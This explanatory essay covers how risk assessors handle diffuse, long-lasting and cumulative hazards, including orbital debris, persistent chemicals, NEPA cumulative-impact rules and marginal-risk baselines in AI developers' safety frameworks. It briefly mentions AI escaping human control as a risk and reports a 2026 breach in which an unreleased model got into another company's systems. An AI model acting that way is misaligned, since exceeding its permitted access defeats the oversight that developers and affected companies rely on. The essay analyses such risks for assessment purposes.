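# Assessing diffuse, long-lasting and cumulative risks from advanced technologies

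## What makes a risk diffuse, long-lasting or cumulative

Risk assessment means estimating what harm an activity, substance or technology may do and how likely that harm is. Engineers and regulators developed much of it for accidents such as reactor failures, dam bursts and refinery fires. It works less well when a hazard has no single place, time or responsible party. For example, the debris orbiting the Earth comes from decades of launches by many countries and from objects breaking up in orbit. Persistent chemicals escape from factories and household goods in small amounts and stay in soil, water and blood for years. Hundreds of millions of people consult AI assistants, and if regular use harms some of them, the harm may not be visible in any single conversation.

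A *diffuse* risk has causes or harms spread over so many places, people or actions that it can't be seen in any single one. A *temporally extended* risk causes harm long after its causes occur, or continues to cause harm long after they stop. A *cumulative* risk arises from many contributions combined, whether they simply add up or also interact. A risk can have one of these properties without the others, and each property disrupts a different step of an ordinary assessment. They are easily confused, partly because climate change, the best-known example, has all three.

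### The ordinary calculation

An ordinary assessment multiplies the probability of an unwanted event (p) by the damage it would do (d). *Definition of Risk*, from TU Delft's online textbooks, writes this as E(d) = p × d, where E(d) is the expected damage. Engineers usually state p per unit of time, so the expected damage is in units such as euros per year.

An accident shows what the formula requires. On 23 March 2005, at 1:20 p.m., explosions and fires at the BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180. In its 2007 final report, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) put the financial losses above $1.5 billion. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for over three hours without drawing any off. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened for six minutes, and liquid shot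 out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it. The liquid evaporated as it fell, and an idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapour.

Suppose an engineer in 2004 had put the chance of such an explosion at one in a thousand per year (the figure is invented). The expected financial loss would have been 1.5 million dollars a year, and managers could have compared that with the cost of connecting the stack to a flare, as BP engineers had proposed in 2002.

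That sum makes sense because the engineer could take four things for granted. First, the event had a location, one unit of one refinery, so the engineer could ask how often such events happen. Second, the source was identifiable and had an owner. The US workplace safety regulator fined BP 21 million dollars, and the CSB addressed 26 recommendations to nine bodies, 25 of which it had closed by the time it published *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). Third, the overfilling, the release and the fire all happened within a day, so a yearly rate covers the whole event. Fourth, anyone could observe the harm, and nobody needed statistics to tell what had killed the people in and around the contractors' trailers.

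Even this disaster had causes that built up slowly, through the actions of many people. The CSB traced it to years of budget cuts, eight earlier serious releases from the same stack that neither BP nor the previous owner investigated, and a low rate of personal injuries that misled BP about how safe the process was. But the explosion gave investigators an event to work backwards from, and a diffuse risk may never produce one.

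The same calculation can miss the harm from a persistent pollutant. The probability of a release, p, is one because releases happen every day, but the damage from one release, d, is too small to measure. Their product is close to zero for every release on the list, and so is the total, although the pollutant may be making people ill. The yearly rate is also misleading, because this year's illness comes partly from releases decades ago, and this year's releases will do damage in years that the calculation leaves out. The illness may appear as a slight excess of a common condition, which no doctor can detect in a single patient.

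Risk analysts have long had richer definitions of risk than the product of probability and damage. Aven (2010) lists expected loss as only one of several definitions in use. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) offers one of the most influential alternatives, based on three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and the risk is the whole table, written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Ordering the scenarios by severity yields a curve that gives the probability of damage at or above any level.

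An analyst can include a slow process in a table of scenarios, for example with the row "the concentration in groundwater passes a harmful level by 2060". The table is less useful for a risk that arises from many contributions. Kaplan and Garrick want the categories of scenario to be mutually exclusive, and ten thousand small releases that do harm only in combination are not ten thousand exclusive scenarios. They also add a row for everything the analyst has failed to think of, and point out that the analyst always has some evidence about such scenarios, because any that had already happened would be on the list. This reasoning is sound for an explosion, but a slow harm can be well under way before anyone notices it, so its absence from the list is much weaker evidence that it has not begun.

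### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and resilience

A *hazard* is a source of danger. *Risk* is the possibility of harm from a hazard, together with how likely and how severe that harm is, and it depends on the safeguards between the hazard and the people it could hurt. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone but poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to someone crossing it in a liner.

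The other terms come from work on disasters. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations online reference, treats disaster risk as the result of a hazard meeting exposed and vulnerable people and places. *Exposure* is the presence of people, buildings and other assets in hazard-prone areas. *Vulnerability* covers the physical, social, economic and environmental characteristics that make those people and assets more susceptible to damage. *Resilience* is the ability to resist, absorb and adapt to a hazard's effects and to recover from them in good time. At Texas City, the flammable liquid was the hazard. The trailers, some 121 feet from the unit's blowdown drum, were the exposure, and their light construction was a vulnerability.

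These definitions apply to diffuse risks if exposure means contact with the hazard, wherever it occurs, rather than presence in "hazard-prone areas". That phrase implies that the area can be mapped and that people can live outside it. This is not possible with a chemical that falls in rain, and an AI assistant reaches people wherever they have a phone.

### Three properties that come apart

A risk can be diffuse without being long-lasting or cumulative. Suppose a faulty batch of a common painkiller reaches a million buyers in one week and, while the drug is in the body, raises the chance of a stomach bleed from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. A hundred extra people bleed, scattered across a country, among a hundred who would have bled anyway, and few doctors see more than one case. The harm is diffuse, but it ends within days, and one buyer's tablets don't make another's more dangerous. Adding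 up the cases doesn't make the risk cumulative, because in a cumulative risk the causes accumulate, and this harm has a single cause.

An unexploded wartime bomb under a building site is a long-lasting risk, but not a diffuse or cumulative one. It may kill someone eighty years after it was dropped. However, it came from one aircraft, lies in one place, and has not grown since.

The Texas City tower is a nearly pure example of accumulation, because liquid flowed into one vessel for hours and none flowed out. The quantity in the tower was a *stock*, an amount that builds up or runs down, and the pumping was a *flow*, the rate at which something adds to the stock or removes from it. Each gallon was harmless alone, and the danger came from the total. The contributions to a cumulative risk can also interact. PreventionWeb's term *compound risk* covers some of these interactions, those in which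 two or more hazards together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

Existing schemes for classifying risks recognise diffuseness and duration better than accumulation. In *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn (1999) proposed eight criteria for judging a risk, building on their work for a German advisory council on global environmental change. The criteria include probability, extent of damage and *ubiquity*, the geographic spread of possible damage. Two others concern duration. *Persistency* is how long the damage lasts, and the *delay effect* is the time between the initial event and its impact. The wartime bomb has delay without persistency. Another criterion is whether anyone can restore the earlier state of affairs. A US National Academies list of attributes for comparing risks similarly separates spatial distribution from effects on later generations. Klinke and Renn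 remark that some damage may accumulate over a long time, but accumulation is not among their eight criteria. For well-understood risks with little potential for catastrophe and low persistency and ubiquity, they hold that the simple formula of probability times damage comes close to the real threat.

Recent classifications of AI risk cover time less fully. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. Polarity, which separates harms caused by one agent from harms that arise among several, partly covers spread over actors, and linearity partly covers interaction. None of the seven measures duration or build-up, even though Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as two separate risks. Chin does cite another taxonomy of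 AI harm that includes timeframe, recurrence and reversibility. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted their causes by entity, intent and timing. Timing there means only before or after deployment, so a harm in the first hour of use and a harm after ten years receive the same code.

The table rates four hazards on all three properties. Its entries are rough judgements, and the last row is much less certain than the others.

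| Hazard | Spread over space and actors | Extension in time | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital debris | Wide: many operators contribute, and all later users of an orbit bear the risk | Long: often years in low orbits, where thin air drags fragments down; centuries or more higher up | Strong, partly by interaction: collisions make fragments that can cause new collisions |
| Persistent chemicals | Wide: many producers and users, with residues far from any source | Long: years to many decades, depending on the substance | Strong: new releases arrive faster than old ones break down |
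| Nuclear waste | Narrow while containment holds: known owners, a limited number of sites | Very long: up to hundreds of thousands of years for some materials | Moderate: the stock grows while reactors run, mostly by simple addition |
| Widely used AI assistant | Wide in its harms, narrow in its source: very many users, few developers | Uncertain: a model may stay in service only briefly, but habits and lost skills could outlast it | Plausible but unproven: one person's repeated reliance, or many institutions relying on the same system |

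Of the four, nuclear waste is most like the refinery. An assessor can name the site and its owner, but the ordinary method fails because the time span is too long. Persistent pollutants are harder to assess. Klinke and Renn rate both the probability and the magnitude of their harm as uncertain, and put them in a class called Pandora's box, after the myth in which evils, once released, cannot be put back.

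With the assistant, the harms are more spread out than the causes. A handful of companies build the most widely used systems, so the source is easier to find than the source of a residue in a river. Slattery and colleagues list relevant categories of harm, such as overreliance, which can bring emotional or material dependence, and a loss of human agency as people hand over key decisions. Their list shows that researchers take such harms seriously enough to include them, but showing that the harms build up with use would take evidence from the same people over years.

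### Rare catastrophes and hidden hazards

The simple formula also works poorly for a sudden catastrophe of low probability, but for a different reason. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths has an expected toll of one death a year, the same as a hazard that kills one person every year. Kaplan and Garrick reject multiplying probability by damage because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as equal, and they use a curve that distinguishes the two. Klinke and Renn put nuclear power plants, dams and large chemical facilities in a class of risks with enormous possible damage and very low probability, which they name after the sword of Damocles.

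In all those cases the event, the source, the period and the harm remain clear. They are difficult to assess because the assessor must estimate a tiny probability from little experience and decide how much weight to give the worst outcome. With a diffuse or cumulative risk, the assessor does not yet know what to estimate the probability of. PreventionWeb's distinction between *intensive* risk (severe, infrequent events) and *extensive* risk (mild, frequent ones) doesn't capture this difference, because both kinds consist of events that people can recognize, such as a village's yearly spring flood.

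Many of these hazards are hard to perceive, but this describes the observer's position rather than a fourth property of the hazards. At Texas City, the level indicator showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, and the separate high-level alarm did not sound. Working instruments would have given the operators the correct level without changing it. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and they count awareness among the safeguards. Ignorance therefore raises the risk by removing a safeguard, but it does not change the hazard.

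How noticeable a risk is also varies independently of how serious it is. People cannot sense weak electromagnetic fields, yet Klinke and Renn report that experts rate both the probability and the magnitude of harm from them as low. They present climate change as the opposite case, holding that its probability and damage are both known and high, but that people ignore the warnings because the damage is far off.

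How widely a harm is scattered does not depend on who is observing it, although the definition of a diffuse risk may suggest otherwise by requiring that no single case show the harm. A health ministry that pooled every hospital's records could detect the hundred extra stomach bleeds, but they would still be scattered across the country. Better detection reveals the harm without changing how widely it spreads, how long it lasts or how it accumulates.

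### The order of an assessment

When a risk has no located event or bounded period, an assessor must first choose how wide an area and how long a span to study, and fix a *baseline*, the state of affairs against which to measure any change. Environmental planners do this in cumulative effects assessment. The assessor must then detect changes and estimate how much of an observed harm is due to a given cause, which is called *attribution*. Only then can the contributions be added up, and a simple sum may be wrong if they interact. Models of orbital debris, for example, have to allow for such interactions.

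An assessor who adds up harms also has to ask whether the total could pass a *threshold*, a level beyond which a system changes abruptly or cannot return to its earlier state by itself. For AI, it is disputed whether many modest harms could end in catastrophe. Much of the evidence can come only from use, so the assessor also has to monitor systems throughout their years in service. Somebody then has to decide who is responsible for a harm that many parties caused, and what limits to set. The philosopher Timothy Morton uses the term *hyperobjects* for things that are massively distributed in time and space relative to humans. The concept is useful here if it would lead an assessor to do any of these steps differently.

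## Drawing the boundaries and choosing a baseline

When harm doesn't come from a single event such as an explosion, an assessor must decide what to count as one hazard, and then what baseline to compare it with, before measuring anything. A poor choice of either can hide a large harm.

### Four ways to define one hazard

Suppose an AI coding assistant tends to suggest an insecure way of storing passwords, and thousands of programmers accept the suggestion. Some of their software runs in hospitals. An assessor could draw the boundary of this hazard in four ways.

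One way to draw the boundary is to assess a single event, such as a break-in to one hospital's computers. Investigators can establish what the intruder did, and the hospital can add up its losses. But the investigators may never connect that break-in with others, and they won't count flawed software that nobody has attacked yet.

Another option is to assess a single source, in this case the assistant. Its developer can measure how often it suggests insecure code and can correct it, and a regulator knows whom to approach. AI developers' safety policies mostly work this way. But even a single source can be hard to delimit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that international standards sort organisations into roles such as AI provider, producer and customer. Some large companies fill several roles at once, and a customer who retrains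 a model starts to act as a producer. The review also finds no standard way of listing the components a system depends on, so assessors can miss risks where one company's product connects to another's. Assessing one source also leaves out the others. A rival's assistant may suggest the same flaw, and two models that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination.

The assessor could instead start from what is affected, such as patients' records, and count every threat to them, whether from this assistant, a competing one or a careless programmer. This brings the contributions together, but it doesn't tell the assessor which contributor should act, and it leaves out anything nobody thought to list. The list can be long, as in guidance on self-driving cars cited by Ziosi and colleagues, where the affected parties include taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as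 drivers and pedestrians.

Finally, the assessor can study the system that spreads the harm, such as the shared code libraries, software suppliers and hospital networks that carry one flaw to many places. This shows how a small failure could become a large one, but it works less well for harms that don't spread. The faulty painkiller in the previous section caused a hundred extra stomach bleeds, but no patient's bleeding made another's more likely. The boundary of the system is also partly arbitrary. Hospitals depend on electricity, payments and transport, so an assessor who followed every link would end up studying the whole economy.

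It usually makes sense to begin assessing a cumulative risk with whatever is affected, because that is where the separate contributions combine. Environmental planners have worked this way for decades.

### Cumulative effects assessment

In cumulative effects assessment, a planner judges a proposed project together with everything else that affects the same river, forest or town. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), an office of the US president, published a handbook on the method in 1997, and Hegmann and colleagues wrote a guide for Canadian practitioners in 1999. Their steps differ in detail, but the main ones are the same. The example below uses invented numbers for a proposed bottling plant that would take water from a salmon river.

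**The planner chooses what to protect**, which the Canadian guide calls a *valued ecosystem component*. Here it is the salmon, because "the environment" is too vague to measure. The choice depends on values as well as science, since people care about salmon and may not care about an insect in the same water.

**The planner sets limits in space and time.** The area includes the whole river and its tributaries, not just the plant's site, because the salmon use the river from their spawning grounds to the sea. The period runs from before the first large withdrawals of water to the end of the plant's thirty-year licence. An area that is too small leaves out other contributors, but comparing the plant's share with the flow of every river in the country would make it look misleadingly trivial.

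**The planner lists past, present and foreseeable actions.** In the dry season the river would naturally carry 10 cubic metres of water per second. Farms and a town already take 2.8, which leaves 7.2. The plant would take 0.2. The planner also counts a housing scheme that would take another 0.6, because it has planning permission. A scheme that is only a rumour would not count, and planners can disagree about cases in between.

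**Estimating the joint effect.** Suppose salmon cannot cross the river's shallows when the flow falls below 6.5. The flow would be 7.0 with the plant alone, 6.6 with the housing alone, and 6.4 with both, which is too low for the salmon. A planner who assessed the two projects separately would have approved both.

The planner then decides whether the effect is significant, looks for ways to reduce it (such as storing winter water for the dry season), and checks the prediction once the projects are running.

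The same example shows why the baseline matters. The plant removes less than 3% of the river's current flow, but all the withdrawals together would remove 36% of its natural flow. Both figures are correct, but the salmon have to live with the 36% reduction. A planner who has only seen the depleted river may also mistake it for the natural one, which is one reason slow harms are hard to detect.

The method requires information about other people's projects and some idea of the level at which harm begins. Real planners seldom have a figure as exact as 6.5, and someone assessing AI would have less information than they do. If the aim were to protect students' ability to write without help, the list of actions would include several companies' assistants and the policies of thousands of schools, so no single company could complete it from its own records.

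### The US rule from 1978 to 2026

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment, but it does not forbid harmful actions. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations on how to comply with NEPA defined *cumulative impact* as the incremental effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out. Under the regulations, such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

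Under this definition, an agency could not leave out a neighbouring project because it was private or another agency's responsibility. It also could not report only the increment, so in the river example it would have had to report the 6.4 as well as the 0.2.

That definition is no longer in force. CEQ removed it in 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, and restored it in 2022 under Joe Biden, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had directed CEQ to issue its NEPA regulations. CEQ concluded that without the order it might have no authority to bind other agencies, so it removed all of the regulations through an interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 11 April 2025. CEQ received about 108,000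 comments, most of them form letters, and adopted the removal unchanged in a final rule of the same title on 8 January 2026.

Agencies now write their own NEPA procedures. The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, rescinded more than 80% of its NEPA regulations in February 2026. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*, the change removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, and the department moved its remaining policies into a handbook.

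The Act still stands, and the Supreme Court has ruled on how much an assessment under it must cover. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), two years before CEQ wrote its definition, the Court said that an agency must consider several pending proposals together if their effects on a region would combine. The Court took a narrower view in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It held that the agency approving an 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects. It also told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference. Agencies can still assess cumulative effects, and the Act may sometimes require them to, but no government-wide regulation defines the task. Environmental assessment laws in Canada and the European Union still call for such assessment.

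### Systemic and structural risk

Cumulative effects assessment works best when many contributions reach the same place. Analysts of systemic risk study failures that spread from one part of a system to another. The International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based organisation that advises on risk policy, published guidelines on these risks in 2018. It defines *systemic risk* as the threat that individual failures, accidents or disruptions pose to a whole system through contagion. The standard example is a bank whose collapse leaves its lenders unable to pay their own debts. The guidelines start with exploring the system, its boundaries and how it behaves, whereas an ordinary assessment would start with a list of hazards. The next step is to build scenarios of how the system might change.

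The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, with significant effects on the EU market or on society that can spread at scale. A model's reach can be enough to make its effects systemic under this definition, even if no failure passes from one user or institution to another.

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the EU definition of systemic risk and conducted a rapid review of how academic writers describe such risks. They found 1,452 unique documents in three databases and included 86 after three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts. They identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. The categories include loss of control over AI, damage to democracy, discrimination, economic disruption, environmental harm, concentration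 of power and irreversible social change. The sources include competitive races between developers, many organisations' dependence on the same few models, and harm that is too subtle or slow to recognise.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks from AI are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than sudden events. Their conclusion describes the literature and is only weak evidence about the risks themselves, because they did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. Their categories would also be hard to add up, because they draw boundaries in different ways. "Environment" and "democracy" are things that AI could affect, while "control" concerns the behaviour of the AI system itself. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend, appears both in a category of risk and among the sources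 of risk. An assessor who scored each category and added the scores could therefore count the same harm twice.

*Structural risk* concerns the conditions under which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea to the debate on AI in a 2019 article, *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure*. They argued that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, and to the person or machine that took it. In one of their examples, AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's missiles and submarines. Each side would then have more reason to fear a first strike, and more reason to strike first in a crisis. A war could follow without any malfunction or malicious user. They wrote that AI can change people's incentives, and that existing incentives, such as competition between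 companies, can shape how people build and use AI.

Kilian developed this into a framework in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, which first appeared in 2024. He separates harms that begin with existing social structures, harms that begin with AI systems and change those structures, and feedback loops in which each makes the other worse. For example, a newspaper losing readers might replace reporters with AI-written articles, lose more readers because the articles are poor, and then cut more reporters. Kilian recommends studying such loops through scenarios and simulations.

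Structural analysis includes causes that no test of a single model could reveal, but its conclusions are harder to test than a measured rate of insecure code. To work out how much AI contributed to the newspaper's decline, an assessor would need to know how the paper would have done without AI, and newspapers were losing readers long before AI arrived. Almost any harm has some structural cause, so the approach gives little guidance on where to stop tracing causes.

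### Small decisions and moving baselines

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how separate choices can add up to a bad result that no one person caused. His example was the loss of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weather, but travellers tended to go by car, bus or plane in good weather and by train in bad. Each choice was reasonable, but the fares did not cover the cost of the service, so the railway ended it.

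Ithaca lost its trains without anyone deciding that it should. Kahn suggested asking whether residents would have promised more money each year to keep the service available than they actually spent on tickets. He thought he would have, but nobody offered him that choice, and he could only decide one journey at a time. The ecologist William Odum later applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Nobody planned to destroy almost half of the coastal marshes in Connecticut and Massachusetts, but that many disappeared between 1950 and 1970 as landowners converted them a piece at a time.

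A *moving baseline* can have the same result even when somebody checks every decision. Suppose a regulator lets each new AI model carry up to 5% more risk than the one before it, and every developer uses the full allowance. If the original risk is R₀, the risk after n releases is

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

After one release the risk is 1.05 times the original risk, and at the fifteenth it passes double. After twenty it is about 2.65 times the original risk, although every release met the rule. If the regulator had compared every model with the original model, the second release would have failed, because its risk was 1.1025 times the original risk.

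The formula assumes that each model replaces the previous one. This often isn't true of *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights (the model's numerical parameters) so that anyone can run a copy. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights. It warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially.

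A percentage increase also doesn't show how large the risk is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Doubling a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster may be tolerable, but a 5% increase in a one-in-ten chance would not be.

A moving baseline is much safer if the permitted increase is zero. European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If twenty systems were introduced in succession under this rule, none would be riskier than the starting baseline. Total risk could still grow if operators ran many more systems.

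### Marginal risk in AI safety policies

AI developers often assess *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the tools available in a certain year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. Safety engineers in older industries more often set limits on total risk. US aviation guidance, for example, allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

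There is a good case for assessing marginal risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change, and dangers that would exist anyway are not a consequence of that decision. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare to give reliable frequencies, but an evaluator can compare how far people get on a task with and without a model. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for ordinary workplaces that want to replace an existing process with AI. Correct answers may be unavailable, too expensive to collect or years away, so the paper proposes comparing the AI system with the process it would replace.

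*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to make such a comparison for a harm like cybercrime. The assessor splits a scenario into parts and estimates a value for each in a world without large language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert advice. The assessor then re-estimates the values for a world where criminals have the models, and the difference is the marginal risk. The method applies less well to a loss of human control over AI, because that harm has no baseline without AI.

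The main dispute is about using competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this idea, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is weaker for some of these than for others. Amazon, for example, mentioned only existing tools and public research, which might include other companies' models. Meta's test was particularly demanding, because a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would reach the critical level.

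OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set conditions on the company's use of the idea. OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These rules may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after a breach in which one of its unreleased models got into another company's systems.

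Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, Anthropic argues that this could backfire. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the related argument that fixed standards could handicap development if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

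Anthropic has added some checks. If it judges that the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits and its efforts to obtain regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to report absolute risk and to delay development where needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. One of the policy's thresholds, for help with developing new biological or chemical weapons, uses a fixed rather than a moving baseline, comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

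Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a useful measure but doubt that competitors' models are a safe baseline. A company would have to know what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. Even a correct comparison may not show that relaxing safeguards is harmless. If two companies' models give bad health advice, more people will receive it than if only one does. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

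Competition can also produce the result Kahn described. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total, which is too large to neglect. In a counterexample from the discussion, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe enough. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%. If one developer drops out, it falls only to about 86%, because the other two will probably succeed anyway. Each company could therefore truthfully say that its participation adds about three percentage points, even though the three together cause almost all of the danger.

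The counterexample disproves the post's arithmetic but strengthens its objection to marginal risk. It also gives some support to Anthropic's view that stopping alone would achieve little, but none to the idea that the total risk is acceptable. It suggests that large reductions would require all three developers to act together.

Measuring risk against a world without modern AI would keep track of the total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a *pre-AI baseline*, and uses *post-AI baseline* for a comparison that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and warns that under a post-AI baseline every model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Even guidance meant to make releases safer can have this problem. *Frontier Open-Weight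 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, so as closed models improve, an open model has to be more capable to receive that testing.

A pre-AI baseline becomes harder to use over time. To compare a new model with the tools of 2023, an evaluator has to find people willing to work with only those tools, and has to guess how criminals and their targets would have behaved without anything newer. The comparison also counts risk that earlier models created as if it came from the newest one. It therefore makes more sense to report comparisons with both the previous model and the pre-AI baseline than to replace one with the other. In the example of the twenty releases, the last model carries 5% more risk than its predecessor and 165% more than the original. A developer can estimate the 5% by comparing two models.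 An industry-wide version of the 165% would require information about every company's models and safeguards, which no single developer has.

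## Detecting slow harm and tracing it to its causes

After choosing a boundary and a baseline, an assessor has to find out whether conditions have changed from that baseline. People can live with a slow or scattered harm for years without noticing it, and an assessor may need decades of measurements to tell a real change from chance. Even when the change is clear, its cause may not be, so the assessor has to calculate separately how much of the harm comes from one source.

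### Why people miss some hazards

Günther Anders, an Austrian philosopher who wrote about technology in the decades after Hiroshima, argued that people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine. He called this the *Promethean gap*, after Prometheus, who gave humans fire in Greek myth. Fuchs treats it as one of Anders's key ideas in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb. In a 1956 passage that Dawsey (2026) quotes, he wrote that people can bomb hundreds of thousands of others but cannot mourn them sufficiently.

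Anders thought that some effects of technology are too large to take in. He called them *supraliminal*, by contrast with subliminal stimuli, which are too faint to notice. According to Political Theology Network's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, he described the new human condition as "historically supraliminal". In a text that the website Aphelis reproduces, he wrote that the people who control nuclear weapons are as incompetent as everyone else at grasping such effects. His remedy, which The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes, was to force oneself to feel as much fear as the danger warrants.

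Anders gives assessors a good reason not to treat calm as evidence of safety, even among specialists. His remedy, feeling fear in proportion to the danger, is harder to apply because it requires already knowing how large the danger is, which an assessor is usually trying to find out. A nuclear explosion is also easy to detect, even though its consequences are hard to imagine.

In *Risk Society*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) argued that industrial countries were moving from conflicts over the distribution of wealth to conflicts over the distribution of risks. He was particularly concerned with hazards that the senses cannot detect, such as radioactivity and many of the toxins in food. People learn of such hazards through scientific theories, experiments and measuring instruments, so they depend on experts to tell them whether they are in danger.

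In a later essay, Beck used the example of CFCs, which were used as refrigerator coolants. In 1974, about 45 years after the coolant's discovery, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Better instruments alone would not have revealed the danger in the 1930s, because nobody yet had a reason to look for it. By Beck's argument, an assessor must therefore ask who decided what the existing monitoring should measure and what it could have found, since a clean result is not reassuring if the instrument could not have detected the hazard.

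Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, uses the term *slow violence* for destruction that happens gradually, out of sight and often long after its cause, and that people tend not to count as violence. He drew on the sociologist Johan Galtung's idea of structural violence, harm that comes from inequalities of power rather than from any one person's act. HVL's *Rob Nixon*, a summary from a Norwegian university, gives the example of the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India. The gas killed thousands of people, and the pollution will affect residents for decades, so a death toll from the first week would include only the sudden part of the harm.

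Nixon's account suggests that an assessor should keep counting harms after public attention has moved on, and should look most carefully where records are poor, since poor communities often have more pollution and fewer doctors to record its effects. But it doesn't offer a way to determine how many of the later illnesses the pollution caused. Calling a harm "violence" implies that someone is responsible for it, which an assessor still has to show.

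According to all these accounts, it is a mistake to assume that an unnoticed hazard is harmless. But the hazard may be minor, as experts judge weak electromagnetic fields to be. Researchers can test whether people really fail to notice slow changes.

### How quickly a change comes to seem normal

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in an influential one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline. The next generation starts from a smaller stock and treats that as normal, so nobody sees the whole decline. The essay relied on argument and anecdote. Pauly recalled in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that he wrote it quickly to fill a space after another contributor failed to deliver.

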